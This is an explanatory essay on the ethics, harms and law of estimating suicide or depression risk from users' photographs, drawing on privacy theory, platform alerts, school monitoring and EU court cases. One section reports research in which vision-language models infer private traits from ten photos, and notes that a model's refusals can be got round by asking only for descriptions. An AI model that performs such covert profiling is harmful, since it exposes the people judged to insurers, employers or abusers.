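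Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or avoid them, which damages other people's health as well as their own. Users who expected to be scored for depression might similarly stop posting honestly or looking for support online. But Nissenbaum accepts that health purposes can justify passing information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, for example to contain a disease. A defender of screening could argue that preventing suicide is such a purpose, but would have to explain why a company should have the role that she gives to officials.

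Nissenbaum presumes in favour of existing norms because existing practice usually reflects a settled balance of interests. This presumption is only a starting point, so her theory can still accept new practices. She says analysts should then compare the old and new practices by whose interests they serve, which ethical and political values they support, and whether they advance the purposes of the setting. She admits that some norms may have survived only because they suit powerful people.

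The law professor Mihailis Diamantis thinks this comparison would work badly in court. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) argues that the theory asks judges to weigh a long list of contested values without ranking them, and to choose between rival descriptions of the same setting. Google's users might call themselves researchers in a library, while Google might call them consumers or a product for advertisers. Similarly, a user might say she had shared a photograph among friends, while the platform might describe its scanning as part of a free service or a public health programme. Companies have more money and appear in court more often, so Diamantis expects them to win over time. Each practice that survived a legal challenge could then become an established norm, which would make it harder to challenge again. Diamantis does not argue that another theory would do better.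 The objection is stronger against contextual integrity as a legal test than as a way to see what changes when a party picture is turned into a health score.

Nissenbaum acknowledges another limit, which is that her norms apply to meaningful types of information and so don't cover data that appear to have no meaning, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates. The average brightness of a picture seems similar. She also notes that software can group people by their vulnerabilities without using any concept to describe them. An advertising system could learn that people who post dark pictures late at night respond to a certain advert without ever recording the word "depressed". A rule that covered only explicit statements about health would not apply to that system.

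### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt want to directly regulate the conclusions that organisations draw from personal data. In their 2018 blog post *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, they included imminent suicide attempts and susceptibility to depression among the things companies may be able to infer from Facebook data. In the full 2019 article of the same name, they argue that people have some control over how organisations collect their data but very little over how organisations evaluate it.

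Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify but still used for important decisions. A suicide-risk score derived from photographs would meet both descriptions. Before using such a score widely, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
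- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

A platform that scored birthday pictures would struggle with all three requirements. Its answer to the second might depend on whether the score led to a helpline number or an advert. On the third, it would have to admit that most of its flags would probably be wrong. Such requirements have been tried on a smaller scale. Germany formerly required organisations that made predictions for credit scoring to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data. A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute also calls for minimum standards of testing before and after deployment, and for standards on when it is acceptable to infer mental health from unintuitive sources such as clicking behaviour.

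People could also contest an inference after an organisation had made it, but this part of the proposal is weak. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that contesting an inference would not guarantee a change, because organisations would keep their freedom to judge people. They expect organisations to correct a claim such as "Jessie is a homeowner" when Jessie shows that it is false, but nobody can disprove a prediction that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years. A suicide-risk score is more like the prediction about Jade. A platform could read a psychiatrist's letter from the user and still keep the score. Users would therefore be protected mainly by having organisations justify their inferences in advance, and the value of that protection would depend on who checked the justifications. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that organisations should not judge the balance between harm and benefit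 on their own.

### Whether a false inference violates privacy

Many philosophers hold that only true beliefs can reduce someone's privacy. On this view, people whom a model wrongly flagged from their photographs would have lost no privacy, and a company that told others a healthy user was suicidal would have defamed her but not invaded her privacy.

*Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* tests this view with a story about John, whose mother wrote him a letter saying that his father is a convicted murderer. The claim is false, but John believes it and keeps it secret. Someone reads the letter without permission and believes it too. The reader seems to have wronged John, but has not defamed him, because defamation requires telling someone else. Even if the reader did tell others, defamation usually requires knowing that the claim is false or being reckless about it, and this reader sincerely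 believed it. The article considers two explanations, that the wrong is something like an attempted invasion of privacy, or that some falsehoods can reduce privacy after all.

A platform that held a mistaken score and told nobody would be in a similar position to the person who read the letter. There are also reasons specific to risk scores for treating a mistaken flag as a privacy problem. A risk estimate of 3% can be accurate for someone who is well, and the mistake arises only when someone reads it as "this user is suicidal". To correct that belief, the user must give up more privacy by describing her real state of mind or handing over medical records. And since the platform cannot tell which flags are right, it handles them all the same way. Whether a flag is correct affects how much it reveals, but makes little difference to the user's loss of control.

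### What a photograph contains besides its subject

People rarely check everything in a photograph as carefully as they choose their words, although writing style can also reveal things they did not mean to disclose. A picture meant only to show a new sofa may also show a face in a mirror, a packet of tablets, a child, the view from the window and the state of the carpet. Each of these could suggest to a stranger something about health, income or address.

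*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) reviews research in which models combined clues from several images into increasingly detailed personal profiles. A user therefore cannot protect herself just by checking each picture before she posts it.

Photographs do not necessarily reveal more about mental health than text does. A message can state outright that the writer feels hopeless, and the evidence that a photograph's colour or composition indicates depression is weak. But a photograph also exposes many other things, including things about other people, and gives anyone guessing at the uploader's mood plenty to misread.

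### Why it is hard to make photographs anonymous

Researchers can disguise text to some extent. Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, trained models on Reddit posts and paraphrased every example they printed, so that readers could not find the author by searching for the words. Photographs cannot be disguised as well. Blurring the faces would remove much of what Badian and colleagues' model used, such as whether people looked sad, and would leave homes, clothes and landmarks visible. Anyone who found the same picture on a public account could still identify its owner, so Badian's team could not simply delete the names and share its images.

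Sharing the model's numbers instead of the pictures would be safer, but some risk would remain. Suppose a team published each volunteer's 24 yearly averages beside their suicide questionnaire result. A Facebook friend who could see the same year of pictures could run them through the same publicly available software, get almost the same 24 numbers and look for the matching row. Rounding the numbers or adding random noise would make this harder, but also make the data less useful to other researchers.

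Wachter and Mittelstadt note that scholars have often linked anonymised data back to individuals, and that what counts as identifiable changes with technology. Data that were safely anonymous in 2018 may not be now. According to *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), someone who has inferred a set of personal traits from images or video can also use those traits to re-identify people or track them from one app to another.

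### An insurer and a set of holiday pictures

The best-documented case of someone drawing conclusions about depression from Facebook photographs involved no software. In 2009 Nathalie Blanchard, a 29-year-old IBM employee in Quebec, was on long-term leave for major depression when the insurer Manulife stopped her monthly payments that autumn. In AP's *Canadian woman loses benefits over Facebook photo* (2009), Blanchard says that when she called Manulife, the company told her she was available for work because of Facebook. The pictures showed her at a Chippendales show, a birthday party and on a beach holiday.

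Manulife disputed her account. CTV News' *Quebec woman blames Facebook for losing insurance benefits* quotes a spokesman saying that the company would not end a valid claim solely because of information on websites like Facebook. That statement does not rule out the pictures as one reason among several. Time reported that a Quebec court would hear the case on 8 December 2009.

By Blanchard's account, an insurer's agent used pictures of her as evidence that she had recovered from diagnosed depression. The case does not show that an insurer can detect depression from pictures. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Insurance agent saw photos of employee at a bar and on vacation*, Blanchard said she was following her doctor's advice to try to have fun. The pictures could therefore be evidence of treatment or of recovery, and only someone who knew about the advice could tell which. Her lawyer asked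 for a new psychiatric evaluation, so disputing a conclusion drawn from holiday pictures meant undergoing another examination of her mental health.

The case also shows that a low score can do harm. An insurer would have a financial interest in the people a model does not flag, whereas discussion of screening usually concentrates on those it wrongly flags. Suppose 80% of people claiming benefits for a mental illness really had one, and an insurer used a model with the same sensitivity (0.515) and specificity (0.829) as the photograph model. Of every 1,000 claimants, the model would leave 388 ill people and 166 well people unflagged, so about 70% of the unflagged claimants would be ill. These figures are only an illustration, because the photograph model estimated suicide risk and nobody has tested it on claimants, but they show that it would be misleading to treat the absence of a flag as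 proof of health.

### Advertisers

Advertisers can profit from slightly better guesses about a million people without being right about any one of them. Nissenbaum describes how the retailer Target analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers, and how companies that trade in personal data sort people into marketing categories such as "Rural everlasting", for older and less educated people of low net worth in rural areas. Neither example involved photographs or mental health, but together they show that businesses already derive intimate facts from ordinary records and create labels that the people they describe have never heard of.

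The same could happen with signs of distress. Aladağ and colleagues, who used models to look for signs of narcissism in text, warn that others could use such tools for targeted advertising, workplace surveillance or malicious profiling without consent. No technical barrier stops a company from using a score built for suicide prevention to decide who sees adverts for gambling, alcohol or loans. Nissenbaum also points out that companies can sell data, and that almost all privacy policies let them pass data on in a takeover. A company's promise about how it will use a score therefore protects people less if whoever buys the company can change it.

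### Anyone with ten photographs

People with no technical skill can now upload someone's pictures to a general vision-language model and ask what they suggest about the owner's private traits. Doing this no longer requires building a special model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, measured how well this works for a range of private traits. Their 251 volunteers, from 31 occupations, each supplied ten photographs and reported 12 facts about themselves, including age, income, health status, daily routine and personality type. Their system, HolmesEye, uses one model to describe each picture and then look for connections within groups of three. A language model combines the descriptions, generates follow-up questions about anything missing and produces a final answer for each trait.

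| | Average score, all 12 traits | Health group (three traits) | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 75.5 | 78.9 | 11 min 29 s |
| HolmesEye with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.5 | 89.8 | 3 min 23 s |

The human judges were 50 people with higher education who could use search engines. Even without the HolmesEye system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt scored 79.7 from ten photographs, slightly better than the judges. It scored 62.2 with five photographs, and adding an eleventh barely changed its score.

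For health status and several other traits, the scores measure how close the system's answer was to what the volunteer reported, so a score of 88 does not mean that the system was right about 88% of people. The researchers compared their system with other models and with human judges, but not with a program that gave everyone the same average answer, which could score well if most volunteers were healthy. For traits such as occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how well each answer matched, although it was also one of the models being tested.

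The photographs were also easier to interpret than usual. Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their traits, and some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own. A stranger's ten most recent posts would probably contain fewer clues. Most importantly, the 12 traits did not include depression or suicide risk. An accurate guess about someone's routine or general health does not show whether the same model could detect suicidal thoughts.

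Even a wrong guess can do harm, so these limits are less reassuring than they seem. An employer choosing between two applicants could ask a model which one seems less stable. An insurer could use a model to check a claimant's pictures without sending anyone to see the claimant. An abusive partner, who may have thousands of private photographs, could ask for evidence that the other person is mentally ill, then use the answer to frighten her or discredit her to friends. None of them would have to publish an error rate, and the person judged might never learn that anyone had asked.

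Even if a commercial provider trained its model to refuse such requests, a user could ask for a plain description of the picture and draw the conclusion himself. Liu and colleagues point out that describing pictures, one of the main uses of these models, relies on many of the same features as guessing private traits. They also tested smaller open-source models, which people can run without a provider. Using HolmesEye, the open-source Llama-13B scored 76.3, slightly above ChatGPT-4o with a single prompt (75.9). The models in the study are now well behind the best available, so newer ones can almost certainly make these inferences better and at lower cost.

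### Separation and deletion

Supporters of screening can reply that these dangers come from careless handling, and that a platform could contain them by keeping the suicide-prevention system separate from advertising, limiting access to a few trained reviewers, banning transfers to employers or insurers, and deleting each score soon after use. Contextual integrity supports this approach, since Nissenbaum argues that rules can restrict particular recipients or uses of information without stopping its flow altogether. Hospitals hold records far more sensitive than a photograph score, and most people accept this because strict rules govern where the records can go.

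A platform could calculate the score on the user's own phone, show a helpline number there and send nothing back. There would then be no central list of suspected suicidal users for anyone to steal, sell or demand, though a partner who looked through the phone might still see the message.

If a platform deleted every score, it could not check later how many of its flags were right, and users could not contest their scores. A reasonable compromise would be to keep scores for a short fixed period and only anonymous totals after that. Outsiders would need some way to check that the company did this, because users cannot see whether an advertising system has learned from the same pictures.

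Separation and deletion control only the copies that one organisation holds. The photographs remain, and another company or a jealous partner can analyse them again. These measures also do not help people who object to the estimate itself, as many of those who complained about Radar did. Even a platform that never let its scores reach insurers or advertisers would still have assessed the mental health of people who had not asked for it.

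## What happens to people who are flagged by mistake

A mistaken estimate can hurt someone even if it never reaches an insurer or an advertiser, because the company that made it may try to help. Meta's responses range from showing the user a helpline number to a call that sends police to the user's home. None of these responses is known to have started with a score from ordinary photographs. The evidence on mistaken flags comes from written posts, live video, searches, chatbot conversations and the monitoring of school accounts.

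### From a post to a phone call

Facebook's software looks for worried comments under a post. According to Card, comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the posts that reviewers judged most serious, and ones like "Call anytime" under less urgent posts. The software also factors in the day and time of a post, because experts consider Sundays and the early hours of the morning common times for contemplating suicide. A nurse who complains about her life after a night shift could therefore get a higher score than if she had written the same words at noon.

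Human reviewers see high-scoring posts and posts reported by other users, in an order set by the software. Facebook said in 2017 that the reports it marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. If a reviewer thinks the person is at risk, Facebook shows that person helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger looks imminent, a specialised team reviews the case again and decides whether to call the emergency services. The company told The New York Times that reviewers call them in only a minority of cases (*In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*).

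Facebook also helps the police find the person. Antigone Davis, its head of safety, said in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that the company used AI to combine clues about a user's location and choose the right emergency service.

Reviewers at either stage can stop a false alarm, but they have more reason to pass it on. Dismissing a real emergency may contribute to a death, while a reviewer who passes on a false alarm will probably never hear about it. Mason Marks, the law professor who compared hospital and company systems, adds in *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* that a machine's prediction may make reviewers more likely to call the police when they have doubts. The worry is reasonable, but he gives no evidence that this has happened at Facebook.

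Human review would be much less useful for photographs than for written posts. A reviewer can read a post and judge whether the writer was joking, but has no similar way to check a high score based on a year of slightly dark pictures. The reviewer would have to trust the score or look for other evidence by reading the user's posts and messages.

### Counts without outcomes

Facebook and Meta have published several totals for the calls they make to emergency services.

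| Period | Total | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| One month in late 2017 | Over 100 | Wellness checks that began with its software |
| 2017 to September 2018 | Over 1,000 | Wellness checks that began with its software |
| Year to November 2018 | About 3,500 | Reports to emergency responders |
| 2025 | Over 19,000 | Referrals about posts on Facebook and Instagram |

The two totals from 2018 are hard to reconcile because they came out two months apart and one is more than three times the other. The "over 1,000" figure may have been out of date. The 2025 total averages about 52 referrals a day, compared with about 10 a day in 2018, but it covers two apps, and Meta does not say how many of the referrals began with software rather than a worried friend.

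Davis offered the 3,500 reports as a sign of how well the technology was working. They can't show that, because the number would also rise if the software raised more false alarms. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", but Facebook did not know how many of them did. A spokeswoman, Emily Cain, told Marks that the company usually did not learn the outcome because first responders kept it confidential (*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, 2019). The New York Times was told instead that Facebook did not track outcomes because of privacy concerns.

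Neither explanation rules out collecting totals. A police force could report, without naming anybody, that it made 40 visits at Facebook's request and found someone in danger on 15 of them. Meta has published no such figures and no error rate, and its 2026 announcement of the 19,000 referrals did not include their outcomes. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* also notes the lack of public research on the programme's accuracy or effectiveness.

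The New York Times obtained four police reports through freedom of information requests. The one clear success was in Rock Hill, South Carolina, where Facebook gave officers the location of a man who was streaming a suicide attempt, after two other callers had been unable to say where he was. In Massachusetts and Georgia, Facebook called too late to help, because officers had already reached the person. The fourth report, from Ohio, concerns a woman who denied being suicidal. Four reports are too few to estimate an error rate.

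### Alerts to parents

Meta announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that Instagram would also notify parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. The alerts reached supervising parents worldwide in August 2026, and by late October they also covered searches on Facebook, according to Broderick (2026), in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches*.

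The searches that count towards an alert include phrases suggesting that a teenager wants to harm themselves, but also plain words such as "suicide". A 14-year-old who is worried about a friend or writing an essay could easily type these. Instagram blocks such searches and shows helplines instead of results. This may increase false alarms, because someone who finds nothing is likely to try other words, and a few attempts are enough to trigger the alert. Meta says it chose the threshold after analysing search behaviour and consulting experts. It has not published how often teenagers who cross it are at risk.

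In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents about teenagers' conversations with its AI. An employee reads each flagged chat before a parent is alerted, but Meta did not mention such a review when it announced its search alerts. Reading the chat removes some mistakes, but Meta tells reviewers to alert the parent when a teenager's meaning is ambiguous, so many doubtful cases will still lead to alerts.

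Meta is also building a way to call emergency services about adults' and teenagers' conversations with its AI. Deschamps (2026), in *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*, reported that the company had already launched tools to alert first responders in Canada, and that at least one expert thought the new tools could make mistakes. In its own announcement, Meta describes the alerts to first responders as unfinished.

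### Distress, stigma and conflict at home

There is little direct evidence about how people react to a mistaken flag when the response is mild. According to Marks, Greg Simon, who studies suicide prediction from medical records, likens a false positive to a false warning from a car's blind-spot detector, which at worst makes the driver miss an exit. Marks accepts the comparison for mild responses, such as a referral to a counselling centre, but rejects it for most others.

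Unlike a blind-spot warning, even a gentle message such as "we think you might be struggling" shows users what the company believes about them. Someone who is well may find it absurd. Someone who recovered from depression years ago may wonder what she did to look ill again, and may start watching herself for signs of a relapse. No published study measures how often either reaction occurs.

A needless alert to a parent is harder to undo. The parent may search the teenager's room, or refuse to believe that the teenager was researching an essay. Meta acknowledges that the alerts are distressing for parents and sends them expert advice on how to start the conversation. Neither announcement addresses families where a parent is the source of the teenager's distress, and for those teenagers an accurate alert could do more harm than a mistaken one.

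Some families are glad to be alerted. In The Seattle Times and AP's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who received three or four alerts a month from monitoring software, said that families often had no idea anything was wrong and that the alerts made it possible to help. Only correct alerts have this benefit, and parents can't tell whether an alert is correct when it arrives.

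Stigma is more likely to last if the flag enters a medical record. Marks warns that doctors might take a "high risk" patient off a useful medicine, or withhold opioid painkillers after surgery for fear of an overdose. His examples depend on a doctor seeing the prediction, which would not normally happen with a message on Facebook. A doctor might see it if the flag led to a hospital visit, since the hospital would keep notes.

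### Police at the door

In the clearest account of a mistaken wellness check, a person rather than software raised the alarm. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how police came to the New York hotel room of Alicia Raimundo, a visitor from Toronto, after she posted lyrics by the band Billy Talent and an acquaintance reported the post as suicidal. The officers took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours. Raimundo had attempted suicide years earlier but was not struggling that day. A model that knew her history would probably have made the same mistake, with stronger statistical evidence than the acquaintance had.

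Marks argues that such visits can turn violent, and gives several American examples. None of them began with an automated flag.

| Person | How police became involved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Harrison, Dallas, 2014 | His mother asked for help taking him to hospital | Police shot and killed him |
| Anthony Hill, near Atlanta, 2015 | Reports of erratic behaviour | An officer shot and killed him |
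| John Albers, Kansas, 2018 | A caller said he had threatened suicide on a video call | An officer shot and killed him |
| Chelsea Manning, 2018 | People who saw her tweets contacted police | Officers entered her flat with guns drawn |

Marks presents the two cases from 2018 as warnings about reports from social media, but Albers's conversation was on FaceTime, a private video call. The cases do support the narrower claim that a visit meant to help someone can end in that person's death, even when the person who requested it is a mother who knows her son's diagnosis. A company that requests a visit to a stranger will usually know less than she did.

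*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites a count by the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who found that American police killed 1,362 people experiencing mental health problems between 2015 and early August 2020, 23% of all the people police killed in that period. The count includes every kind of encounter, and nobody knows how many encounters there were, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk of a single wellness check. Most checks certainly end without violence. Critics of Facebook's programme also point out that police violence against distressed people falls disproportionately on Black people and other minorities, so a false alarm is more dangerous for users from these groups.

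Marks makes a related argument about who receives the visits, but his evidence is weaker. He cites Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service that reported sending responders to users more than 11,500 times, and notes that Native Americans' share of its texters is more than three times their share of the American population. Those people contacted the service themselves, so the figures don't show whom software would flag.

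American police normally need a warrant to enter a home, but officers sent to check on a flagged person can go in without one if they reasonably believe that entry is necessary to prevent physical harm. Marks questions whether a prediction of unknown accuracy can make such a belief reasonable. The doubt would be stronger for a score from photographs, given how many of those flags would be wrong.

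### Involuntary admission to hospital

The Ohio woman in the police reports had written on Facebook that she was walking home and intended to kill herself when she got there. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts, but he believed she might harm herself. He told her she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. Marks uses the case to show how hard it can be to persuade police to leave, but he cites the wrong article for it, from 2014, and leaves out how explicit her post was. It is unclear from the police report whether Facebook had raised a false alarm.

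Her denial could not prove that she was safe, because people who intend to kill themselves may also deny it. A user flagged because of her holiday photographs would have the same problem. She could tell the officer that she was fine, but he would have no post to ask her about and might assume that the company knew something he did not.

It is unknown how often this happens on Meta's platforms. The nearest figure comes from schools. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that the school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 alerts in four years from Gaggle, whose software monitors pupils' school accounts. The alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation. The district has not published how many of the 72 pupils were in danger. Sam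 Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

Admission might still be worth the distress if it kept people safe. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy tested this in *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a preliminary economic study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone is reported as dangerous there, police take them to an emergency department, where one doctor decides whether to hold them for up to five days. Comparing people who were held with those sent home would be misleading, because doctors try to hold those in most danger.

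The economists instead used differences in how often doctors admitted patients. Some of the 424 doctors in their data admitted everyone they evaluated, and one admitted only 11%. Patients could not choose their doctor, because each doctor took the next urgent case on the list. So patients seen on the same shift by doctors with high or low admission rates should have been much alike, apart from their chance of admission.

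Suppose, to take invented numbers, that strict doctors admit 90% of patients and lenient doctors 60%, and that 1.7% of the strict doctors' patients die by suicide or overdose within three months, against 1.4% of the lenient doctors' patients. The effect of admission is then the difference in deaths divided by the difference in admissions:

(1.7% − 1.4%) / (90% − 60%) = 1 percentage point

That is one extra death for every 100 extra admissions. The real analysis also adjusted for each hospital's shifts and for patients' characteristics. It covered about 16,600 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023, 78% of which ended in admission.

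| Within three months of evaluation | Baseline risk | Increase caused by admission |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points |

These estimates apply only to "judgment calls", the patients whom some doctors would admit and others would send home. The economists estimate in their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* that these patients make up about 43% of those evaluated, and they warn against concluding that every involuntary admission does more harm than good. Patients whom every doctor would admit may well benefit.

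Admission also reduced earnings and led some people to enter homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year. It produced no clear improvement in medication use or outpatient care. More than half of the people evaluated had been employed in the previous year, and people can lose their jobs after several days' unexplained absence, whether or not they are ill. The researchers found no sign that lost tolerance to drugs explained the deaths.

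The result supports Marks's warning that confinement can increase the risk of suicide, and is much better evidence than he had. He relied partly on the high suicide rate just after people leave hospital, which could simply reflect how ill they were when they went in.

The one-point increase can't be applied directly to someone a platform flags by mistake, because the people in the study were already at high risk on average. Somebody had usually seen or heard something alarming. An emergency department might also send a well person home more readily. But the hospital can't be relied on to catch a platform's errors when it admits nearly four in five people and the decision depends partly on which doctor is available. In Allegheny County, a government official screens reports from relatives and neighbours by phone and turns down 16% of them. Police officers can skip that step, so if a wellness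 check led to a referral, there would be one fewer chance to catch the error.

### Prosecution

Marks warns that in some countries a wellness check could end in a criminal case. His 2019 article lists Singapore, where attempted suicide then carried up to a year in prison, as well as Malaysia, Myanmar, Brunei and Saudi Arabia. Singapore abolished the offence in 2020 and Malaysia in 2023. Marks cites no prosecution that followed a report from a platform.

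In countries where attempting suicide is a crime, having suicidal thoughts is not an attempt, so a person flagged by mistake should not face charges. Police who suspected an attempt could still question them. The main danger is to people flagged correctly, who might be prosecuted because a company tried to save them. A platform that operates in these countries should count that as a potential harm of its accurate flags.

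### Flagged photographs in a Kansas school district

The closest thing to evidence about pictures comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software checked them for nudity, not depression. The software scans what pupils write and store on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. A Gaggle employee checks each match, and the company alerts the school if the employee thinks it may be serious.

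AP obtained data on the district's alerts through a public records request. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be false alarms. More than 200 of these came from homework. Natasha Torkzaban, then a student, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

These false alarms had already passed human review, so we can't assume that Meta's reviewers catch nearly all of theirs. But the alerts cover every category, so the share of suicide alerts that were wrong could be higher or lower. School officials also decided which alerts were wrong, and they might have dismissed some pupils who needed help. Officials said that the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

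Gaggle's software also flagged pupils' photographs as nudity. According to the Student Press Law Center's *SPLC Letter to LHS Budget* (2024), written to the newspaper at Lawrence High School, pupils said the pictures showed girls in tank tops and a fully clothed person lying on a couch. The school called the pupils in to explain themselves, but the software had already removed the files from their accounts, and the school could not view them. Lurye reports that pupils proved the mistake with copies they happened to have on their own devices. According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024), they got their pictures back only after months of complaints.

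Anybody can look at a photograph and see whether the person in it is wearing clothes. The system still got it wrong, and the pupils needed the picture itself to prove the mistake. If a model flagged the same photography class for depression, the pupils would have no equivalent proof, because a picture of a girl on a couch does not show whether the photographer is depressed.

Nine current and former pupils sued the district in 2025, claiming that the searches violated their constitutional rights, and the case continues. A federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open-records law (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The district has since replaced Gaggle with other software that still looks for self-harm concerns, threats and lewd images (Lawrence Journal-World, *School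 district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*).

The share of false alarms in Lawrence became known only because the school district, as a public body, had to release its records, which companies such as Meta do not have to do.

### Responders, ignored alarms and people who stop posting

Mistaken flags also take up other people's time. Police spent two hours with Raimundo. If each of Meta's 19,000 referrals in 2025 took one officer that long, the total would be 38,000 hours. Among a million users, the photograph model would wrongly flag roughly 169,000 people. Sending one officer to each of them for two hours would take 338,000 hours, or about 170 officers working full time for a year. No police force would agree to that, so a photograph system could involve the police only if something else first narrowed the list.

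Needless alerts also make useful ones easier to ignore. A parent who has had three false alarms about school essays may well delete the fourth message unread. In Lawrence, staff handled about 80 needless alerts a month, and the district later changed the settings to reduce them, though it may now miss some real ones. Meta says it limits its messages to parents because sending too many would make them less useful.

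Users may also hide what they feel. Marks told MPR News that people who fear a visit from the police might stop talking openly about suicide. Facebook has published no data that test this prediction. It has some support from the experience of the Vancouver counsellor, who says that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Adults who disliked Facebook's system had fewer options in 2018, when the only way to opt out was to stop posting or delete the account.

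Friends who know that Facebook's software treats a worried comment as a sign of danger might also hesitate to write "Are you ok?" under a gloomy post, in case it brought the police. The software would then lose a signal, and the person would lose some of the support that might have helped most.

For ordinary photographs, the equivalent would be to post only bright, sociable pictures. Anyone who wanted to avoid a flag, including people at risk, could easily do this, and the model would gradually lose whatever accuracy it had. Facebook has given this risk as a reason for secrecy. Davis said that publishing too many details would let people "play games with the system". Secrecy also prevents users from learning that they needn't worry about posting a night-time photograph, if that is the case.

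### Whether an unexpected question does harm

Research doesn't support the common worry that raising the subject of suicide could put the idea into someone's head. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 pupils at six high schools in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, those who had answered the questions were no more distressed and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than the others. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 papers and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them.

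This is good evidence that a platform would not make healthy people suicidal by asking them how they are. It applies best to a question that every user receives. In the New York trial, whole classes answered the survey, so no student had reason to feel singled out. A flagged user gets the question because a system has classified her as at risk, and she may want to know what information it used and who else has seen it. The people in these studies also generally knew that they were answering researchers' questions, while she has not agreed to take part in anything.

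A company could test the difference by recruiting volunteers who agree that they may receive a message at some point, sending it to a random half of those the model flags, and comparing the two groups' distress and trust a few weeks later. The result would not apply to police visits, because the research on asking concerns written questions and conversations, and a person who does well after a questionnaire might do badly after officers search her room.

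## How the law treats an inferred mental-health risk

In the European Union, a company would need a legal ground to estimate suicide risk from users' photographs, whatever it did with the result. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has governed almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. The United States has no federal equivalent, and American users' protection depends largely on the state they live in.

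### When a photograph becomes health data

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes most pictures on a named account. An organisation needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to use such data. Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data, which includes data about physical or mental health, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

Article 9 of the GDPR applies to a photograph if an organisation processes it to deduce something about a person's health, but not just because the photograph shows something about their health. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of video footage of a person in a wheelchair, which is not special category data in itself. The GDPR's preamble also counts "disease risk" as health data, whatever the source, so an estimate that a named user is probably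 suicidal fits the definition well.

In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that publishing data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact counts as processing special category data. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule requiring officials' declarations of private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, to be published online. A partner's name is not sensitive by itself, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

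A year later the Court applied similar reasoning to Facebook in Case C-252/21, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. The German competition authority had objected to the company linking people's visits to other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts. The Court held that Article 9 covers this if the data reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Article 9 would therefore protect a user wrongly flagged as suicidal as much as one flagged correctly. It would also protect a husband if a system drew a conclusion about his mental health from his wife's pictures.

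The 2023 judgment and Case C-21/23, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), make it difficult for a platform to argue that a flag with a 3% chance of being right reveals nothing about anybody. *Lindenapotheke* concerned a pharmacy that sold medicines on Amazon. The Court treated customers' orders as health data even though a buyer might have wanted the medicine for someone else, so certainty is not required. No judgment has yet dealt with a score derived from ordinary photographs.

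A broad reading of these cases could bring almost everything under Article 9. A wedding picture may indicate sexual orientation and a picture of a church may indicate religion, and a photo-sharing site could not operate if every upload needed an exception. The Court has not said how indirect an inference can be and still fall under Article 9. That uncertainty matters more to a company that only stores pictures than to one that has built a model to draw the inference.

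### Four possible exceptions

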